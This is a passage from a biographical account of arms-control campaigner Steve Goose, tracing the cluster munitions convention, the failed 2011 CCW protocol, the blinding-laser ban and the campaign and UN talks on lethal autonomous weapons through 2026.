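The convention forbids members to help anyone use cluster munitions. American allies feared that their soldiers could face prosecution if US forces used them in a joint operation. An American official, Stephen Mull, said US warships carrying the weapons would be unable to deliver disaster relief to member countries. Human Rights Watch replied in Common Dreams (2008) that the same wording in the Mine Ban Treaty had caused no such trouble in 11 years.

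The CMC accepted that members could take part in joint operations. Goose also accepted that soldiers needed protection if they assisted unintentionally, but thought national laws and declarations could provide it, as they had under the Mine Ban Treaty. He opposed adding text that might weaken the ban on assistance.

The Swiss ambassador who handled the issue limited her consultations to fewer than twenty delegations. Military bases were the last obstacle. Britain was legally responsible for bases that the United States controlled in practice, such as Diego Garcia, and the Americans probably kept cluster munitions at many of them. Britain asked for an explicit right to "host" allies like the United States. Many other delegations saw this as an escape clause, and O'Ceallaigh removed the word "host".

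The resulting Article 21 allows members to join military operations with countries that might use cluster munitions, but members must try to discourage them from using them. On the last day of negotiations, CMC representatives asked O'Ceallaigh, Britain and Canada to state the ban on assistance more clearly. Canada refused, and O'Ceallaigh worried that the CMC might reject the whole treaty, but it did not. Goose called the article "the only stain on the fine fabric of the treaty text" and asked governments to put on record that it did not permit deliberate help or indefinite storage of foreign stocks.

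A statement in the Canadian parliamentary record on openparliament.ca defends Article 21 as the provision that allowed Canada and many other states to join. That is probably true, and accepting the article was a sensible compromise for the campaign, but it left a lasting ambiguity. Sixteen years later, Mary Wareham (2024), in *Statement on Interpretive Issues at the Convention on Cluster Munitions*, was still asking members to say what they thought the article allowed.

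### The rival protocol of 2011

The CCW continued its own talks after Dublin. In November 2008 Goose told its members in his *Statement to the Final Plenary of the Convention on Conventional Weapons* (2008) that their latest draft would require nothing of the big users that they did not already do or plan. He suggested that they adopt a political declaration instead. By November 2011, when the CCW met for a review conference, the United States was backing a new draft with these main terms:

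- a ban on cluster munitions made before 1980
- permission to use newer ones if no more than one percent of their submunitions failed, or if they had a safeguard such as a self-destruct device
- a delay of 12 years during which members could keep using newer weapons that did not meet the standard

The State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, made the American case for the draft protocol in *CCW Protocol on Cluster Munitions Would Have Immediate and Tangible Humanitarian Effect* (2011). He said that countries outside the Convention on Cluster Munitions held 85 to 90 percent of the world's stocks, and that many of them would never join. By his account, the protocol would immediately prohibit more than two million American cluster munitions, about a third of the US stockpile and more than all the convention's members together had eliminated. It would also require countries to report on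 their stocks and assist victims, while the convention's members would remain bound by their stricter rules. William Lietzau, a Pentagon official, added that the convention had exemptions too. He called a one percent failure rate an objective, measurable test that in many ways addressed the humanitarian concerns more directly than some of the convention's criteria.

Goose objected mainly to the precedent. He told Democracy Now! (2011) that governments had never before followed a humanitarian treaty with a weaker one on the same subject, and he called the attempt outrageous. He argued that the draft would give "political and legal cover" to countries that wanted to keep using the weapons. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *Global public outcry at US plans to allow use of cluster bombs* (2011) added the practical objections that armies were unlikely to use munitions more than thirty years old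 anyway and that every known use since 2008 had involved newer ones. It also cited the M85, which supposedly failed less than one percent of the time but had failed more than 10 percent of the time in Lebanon.

Koh judged the draft by how many weapons it would remove, while Goose was concerned with what it would authorise. Ireland took a position in between. Its parliament recorded that the government saw value in binding countries outside the convention, but only through a text compatible with the convention (Oireachtas, 2012).

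On 25 November more than 50 governments declared that there was no consensus, and the protocol failed. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Bombs* (2011) credited the defeat to an alliance led by Norway, Austria and Mexico, with support from the Red Cross, UN agencies and the CMC. Arms Control Today's *Cluster Munitions Protocol Fails* put the CCW's membership at 114, so the opponents were a minority. Goose had called the consensus rule a tyranny in 2006, but it had now protected his treaty, since the protocol might well have passed under majority voting.

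Koh was right that the big stockpile holders' alternative to the protocol was no treaty, and the CCW has not returned to the subject. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2017), in 2017 the Pentagon in effect abandoned its plan to stop using cluster munitions with failure rates above one percent after 2018. A treaty would have been harder to drop than a Pentagon policy, but two-thirds of the Senate would have had to approve it first, and its 12-year delay would still have allowed the same weapons in 2017. On the evidence since, Goose gave up less by blocking the protocol than Koh claimed.

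### The convention in 2026

The convention has 112 members. Lithuania left on 6 March 2025, the first country to do so, and Vanuatu's membership took effect a year later. Mines Action Canada (2026), presenting the CMC's annual monitoring report, found no confirmed use, production or transfer by any country since it joined the convention. Members have destroyed all the stocks they declared, 1.49 million cluster munitions containing 179 million submunitions. The American stocks Koh wanted to outlaw had more munitions, two million, but fewer submunitions, which he put at just over 100 million.

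In Dublin Goose had predicted that the treaty would also deter governments that stayed outside it, as the landmine ban had, but the record on this is poor. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, all non-members, used cluster munitions in the period the 2026 report covers. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 927 of them in Ukraine. Attacks caused 946 of these casualties and leftover duds caused the other 117. The total was nearly 240 percent higher than in 2024, according to MAG (2026), and the third highest since 2010, according to B.T.'s *Flere end 1000 er blevet dræbt eller såret af klyngebomber i 2025* (2026). The worst year was 2022, with at least 1,172 casualties.

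The United States began sending Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023. In August 2026 the State Department notified Congress of a plan to move nearly 50,000 more American-made cluster munitions from Turkey to Ukraine. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026) noted that one of the private companies involved is from Bulgaria, which belongs to the convention. The plan raises the question of assistance, which Goose had wanted settled in Dublin. In December 2025 the United States also voted for the first time against the UN's annual resolution supporting the convention, joined only by Russia.

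### The 2022 declaration

Bombs, rockets and artillery shells that carry a single warhead also kill civilians when armies use them in towns. No government would give up all of these weapons, so campaigners sought limits on where armies use them. In Dublin in November 2022, governments endorsed the Political Declaration on the Use of Explosive Weapons in Populated Areas, committing to restrict or refrain from such use when it is likely to harm civilians. The declaration is not legally binding and leaves each government to judge what is appropriate. The United States endorsed it, though it has joined neither the landmine ban nor the cluster munition ban.

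Goose had been writing about the subject since at least 2014. Human Rights Watch says he was centrally involved in the declaration's adoption but does not describe his role.

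## The campaign against autonomous weapons and the change of post in 2024

Governments agreed to ban mines and cluster munitions only after these weapons had killed civilians for decades, but they prohibited blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them widely. Goose later cited the laser ban as evidence that governments could also prohibit weapons that choose their own targets before they were widely used.

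### Blinding lasers

The 1995 protocol to the CCW bans the use of laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. It also bans governments from transferring such weapons to anyone, but not from making or storing them. It does not cover a laser that blinds someone incidentally while serving another military purpose, such as disabling a tank's sights.

The Red Cross, which had been working alone on the medical and legal questions, appealed to the Arms Project for help. The project contributed evidence that the weapons were real. In May 1995 it published its findings from US government documents, and its staff took them to officials in Washington and several European capitals. The US government had held that intentional blinding was lawful and that lasers needed no regulation. On 1 September it reversed both positions, but exempted lasers aimed at optical equipment and sensors.

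The exemption had a practical purpose. The day before, the US Army had awarded a $17 million contract for the Laser Countermeasure System, an "anti-optical" weapon mounted on an M-16 rifle. The Army admitted that it could burn out a person's retinas from 3,000 feet away. The US delegation in Vienna insisted on the same exemption in the protocol and got it. But on 12 October, while the delegation was still arguing for the exemption, Washington cancelled the weapon. Human Rights Watch attributed the cancellation to the new policy against blinding and to the Pentagon's recognition that the weapon had little military use.

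The organisation says Goose was centrally involved in the protocol's adoption, but its account of the 1995 campaign describes the unit's work without naming him. As the unit's Washington director, he may well have handled some of the meetings with American officials.

Human Rights Watch's *The Growing International Movement Against Killer Robots* (2017), which the organisation lists among Goose's articles, cites the protocol as a precedent. The comparison holds in one respect. The protocol defined the banned weapon by its purpose, so armies could still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. The article similarly accepted military use of artificial intelligence and called for stopping only research that was explicitly intended for fully autonomous weapons or could serve no other purpose.

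But a blinding laser is a particular device, whereas autonomy is a way of operating that engineers can build into a gun, a missile or a drone. The article's own examples show how hard such weapons are to classify. South Korea has placed sentry guns on its border with the North that detect movement and alert a soldier, who decides whether to fire. One of the developers said that the original version could fire automatically and that customers had asked for safeguards. Under a ban, the same gun could therefore be legal or illegal depending on how its owner had set it up. An American anti-ship missile is even harder to classify, because a person chooses the target but the missile then flies several hundred miles out of contact and identifies the ship by itself.

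Blinding lasers were also easy to give up. The Pentagon does not seem to have fought very hard for the laser rifle, whereas the United States has called autonomous weapons a potential "force multiplier". The 1995 protocol shows that a consensus body can ban a weapon in advance when the major powers don't much want it.

### *Losing Humanity* and the new coalition

Human Rights Watch took up autonomous weapons in November 2012 with the report *Losing Humanity*, published with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer who worked for both, was the main author. The report recommended a treaty and national laws against developing, producing or using fully autonomous weapons. It identified forerunners of such weapons under development in at least six countries. Goose also published an article that month, *The Future of Global Warfare: Killer Robots*. The Pentagon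 issued its first policy directive on autonomy in weapons in the same month, and later said that the policy neither encouraged nor prohibited the development of autonomous weapons.

Non-governmental organisations had already met in New York in October 2012 and agreed to form the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which they launched publicly in London in April 2013. That explains why an older Human Rights Watch page on Goose dates the founding to 2013 and the newer one to 2012. Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, has also used both dates. In a March 2018 article for Human Rights Watch (2018), she wrote that the campaign began five years earlier, but her staff biography gives 2012.

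Both of Goose's biographies say that he and Human Rights Watch co-founded the campaign. The Future of Life Institute's *Six experts explain the killer robots debate* (2018) calls Wareham its founder. Both can be true if several organisations created it together, but the evidence suggests that Wareham ran it. She coordinated the campaign until March 2021, according to Human Rights Watch's *Mary Wareham*. Wareham (2018) also wrote the campaign's report on the April 2018 meeting of governments on autonomous weapons, drawing partly on notes by Docherty and two Harvard students. Goose directed the division that employed Wareham and Docherty, and he argued the campaign's case in print.

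The campaign got governments to discuss its subject much faster than its predecessors had. Within about six months of the launch, the CCW's members agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, and they first met on the subject in May 2014. Pakistan, which had helped to block a landmine ban in the same forum, was the first country to call for a ban on autonomous weapons. By the time of the 2017 article, supporters included Bolivia, Cuba, Egypt, the Holy See and more than 3,000 artificial intelligence and robotics experts, but none of the leading military powers.

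### Whether a machine can obey the laws of war

Goose's legal argument started from the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters. The laws of war also require proportionality, which makes an attack unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. He doubted that a machine could make either judgement reliably. Proportionality was the harder one, because nobody could program a robot for the infinite number of possible situations.

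Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, gave the best-known reply in *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, a 2015 exchange with Goose in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. Arkin (2015) thought robots might eventually do better than human soldiers, given how often soldiers massacre civilians. A robot feels no anger and does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target is uncertain. He added that designers could avoid "scenario fulfillment", the human tendency to see what one expects, which contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

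Arkin did not think such machines were close. He wanted to confine them to narrow tasks, such as clearing rooms or finding snipers, and to wars between states, where soldiers are less likely to meet civilians. They would work beside human troops, who could override them. He supported a moratorium on developing and deploying the machines until researchers had shown that they would save civilians.

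In 2015, neither Arkin nor Goose wanted armies to use these weapons. But Arkin wanted a moratorium that would end if the technology proved good enough, and a large research programme to find out whether it could. Goose wanted a permanent ban that also covered development, which would rule out research like Arkin's and leave his hypothesis untested.

Arkin's standard of comparison is better than Goose's. Goose showed that machines might break the law, but soldiers break it too, so the relevant question is which would break it more. Goose's point about programming is also outdated, since modern systems learn from examples and don't need a separate rule for every situation. However, Arkin gave reasons why a robot could behave better than a soldier, but no evidence that any robot did. A system that learns from examples can also fail badly in conditions its designers never tested, and such conditions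 are common in war.

### Responsibility and the decision to kill

A court could convict a commander who deliberately used an autonomous weapon to kill civilians. Goose worried about cases where the weapon did something nobody foresaw. He argued that it would then be unfair, and legally impossible, to hold the commander responsible, and that the programmers and manufacturers would probably escape liability too. The victims would get no redress, and nothing would deter similar killings.

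Kenneth Anderson, the Arms Project's first director, was among the most prominent opponents of a ban. He and Matthew Waxman, a law professor at Columbia University, argued against it in a 2013 essay for the Hoover Institution, *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They replied that trying individuals for crimes is only one way to enforce the laws of war, and that governments are answerable for what their forces do. They thought it would be a mistake to give up machines that might reduce the harm of war just to preserve one kind of accountability.

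The accountability gap is also narrower than Goose suggested. A commander who releases a weapon among civilians without knowing what it will do has acted recklessly, and may have broken the existing rule against indiscriminate attacks. But recklessness is difficult to prove, and a government's liability does little for people whose government won't admit anything. National laws that assign responsibility in advance could address part of the problem without a ban.

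The campaign objects on moral grounds to letting a machine take a human life, whether in war, policing or border control, however well the machine performs. Goose's article argued that a machine cannot understand the value of a life and that letting it decide to end one undermines human dignity. It also cited the Martens Clause, a rule more than a century old that protects people in cases no treaty covers by appealing to "the dictates of public conscience".

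Arkin, by contrast, saw a moral imperative to use a machine if it would kill fewer civilians than a frightened soldier, because refusing would mean accepting the extra deaths. Anderson and Waxman made a similar argument. Goose called the basic question philosophical in his article, but when he weighed soldiers' lives against civilians', he assumed that the weapons would put civilians in more danger. Anyone who holds the moral objection consistently must be willing to oppose the machine even if it is safer. That position is respectable, and many people take a similar view of torture, but it is harder to persuade a defence ministry to accept it.

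### Arms races and the choice of a total ban

On security, Goose worried that if one country acquired autonomous weapons, others might feel they had to follow. Dictators and armed groups could get hold of them, and a robot would never refuse an order to fire on a crowd. He also worried that leaders might go to war more readily if they risked fewer of their own soldiers.

As Anderson and Waxman pointed out, the last of these worries applies to anything that keeps soldiers safer, and few people would want to make troops more vulnerable so that politicians hesitate to go to war. They also argued that the countries most likely to build autonomous weapons were the least likely to accept a ban.

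Their main objection was that autonomy would arrive gradually. Armies would automate one function after another, reducing the human role each time, so negotiators would struggle to distinguish permitted weapons from prohibited ones. They preferred governments to develop shared standards for designing and using the weapons under the existing laws of war. Arkin likewise wanted an agreed definition before any decision on a ban.

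Goose argued that a complete prohibition is clearer than restrictions and easier to enforce, leaves less room for interpretation, and attaches more stigma to the weapon. Regulation would let governments own the weapons, and he expected that some would be tempted to use them illegally. He had drawn this lesson from mines and cluster munitions. It applies poorly to autonomous weapons, because an inspector can recognise a landmine but may not be able to tell from the outside whether a drone will wait for a human decision. Governments would also have to agree on what the ban covered before they could state it simply, and the article took several paragraphs to distinguish autonomous weapons from "automatic" ones, such as the guns that protect ships from incoming missiles.

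The campaign has since broadened its language. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* describes the campaign's policy as a call for "new international law to ensure human control over force". That wording could cover both banning some systems and regulating others.

### Thirteen years of talks

The 2017 article called for the ban to be negotiated in the CCW, despite Goose's complaints about its consensus rule. It proposed that governments start formal negotiations after their review conference in December 2016 and finish a protocol within one or two years. It also criticised the CCW's habit of setting low goals and moving slowly.

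The talks continued for years without producing a treaty. In November 2022 Human Rights Watch called for negotiations in "a more appropriate forum", as Common Dreams reported. In *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024), the organization blamed India, Israel, Russia and the United States for exploiting the consensus rule.

Supporters of a treaty also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. Its disarmament committee passed a first resolution in November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. Computer Weekly listed the opponents as Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia, and China and Israel among those abstaining. The committee's vote in 2024 was 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions. In the full Assembly that December, 166 states voted in favour,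 up from 152 the year before, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. The committee passed another resolution in November 2025 by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. It asked the CCW to complete the elements of an agreement with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. In 2026, 163 states voted in favour.

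Support for a treaty is weaker than these majorities suggest, because voting for a resolution commits a government to very little. At another CCW review conference in Geneva in November 2026, about 100 countries backed binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Farge, 2026, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, Reuters).

The conference could work from a definition of lethal autonomous weapons that nearly 130 countries had agreed on in September, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Reaching agreement took more than twelve years from the first meeting, which suggests that Anderson and Waxman were right about how hard it would be.

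Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference launch negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the proposal was weakened, though Magnus Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that supports a treaty. A clear majority at first backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts were in square brackets. During Friday night, the "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to both, and neither remained by half past three.

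Governments agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but left open whether it would be legally binding. The Swiss chairman, Julien Thoeni, called this a significant achievement. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations to begin by 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quoted the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who spoke of a glass "half full or half empty". The agreement looks weak, since the consensus rule lets Russia or the United States block a binding text in 2028 as easily as in 2026.

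Løvold concluded that governments serious about a treaty must now pursue it elsewhere, as they did for mines and cluster munitions. If, as Goose argued, one country's autonomous weapons push its rivals to build their own, a treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel would leave most of that pressure in place. It could still bind many of the countries that might otherwise buy the weapons, and give campaigners a standard to hold the others to.

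Time is also running out for a pre-emptive ban. According to the 2017 article, most people agreed that fully autonomous weapons did not exist. By November 2026, activists were saying that armed drones able to strike targets independently had already been used in a few conflicts, although no army had deployed them widely.

### Goose's posts since 2024

Goose's 22 years as director of the Arms Division ended in April 2024, when Human Rights Watch merged it into a larger division. His staff page still listed his new title, arms campaigns director, in September 2025. It is unclear whether he still holds the post in December 2026.

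Goose no longer runs the organisation's arms work. Wareham managed it after the merger as a deputy director of the new division. By June 2026 Verity Coyle, who came from Amnesty International, was overseeing it at the same rank, according to Human Rights Watch's *Verity Coyle*. Her responsibilities include landmines, cluster munitions and autonomous weapons, and cover most of what Goose used to direct.

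His time as chair of the ICBL also ended in 2024. Human Rights Watch says he became chair in 1997, though it may be counting his earlier post as chair of the ICBL's Treaty Working Group.

His two Human Rights Watch biographies mention only one award or honour, the ICBL's Nobel Peace Prize, and there is no sign elsewhere of one given to him personally.
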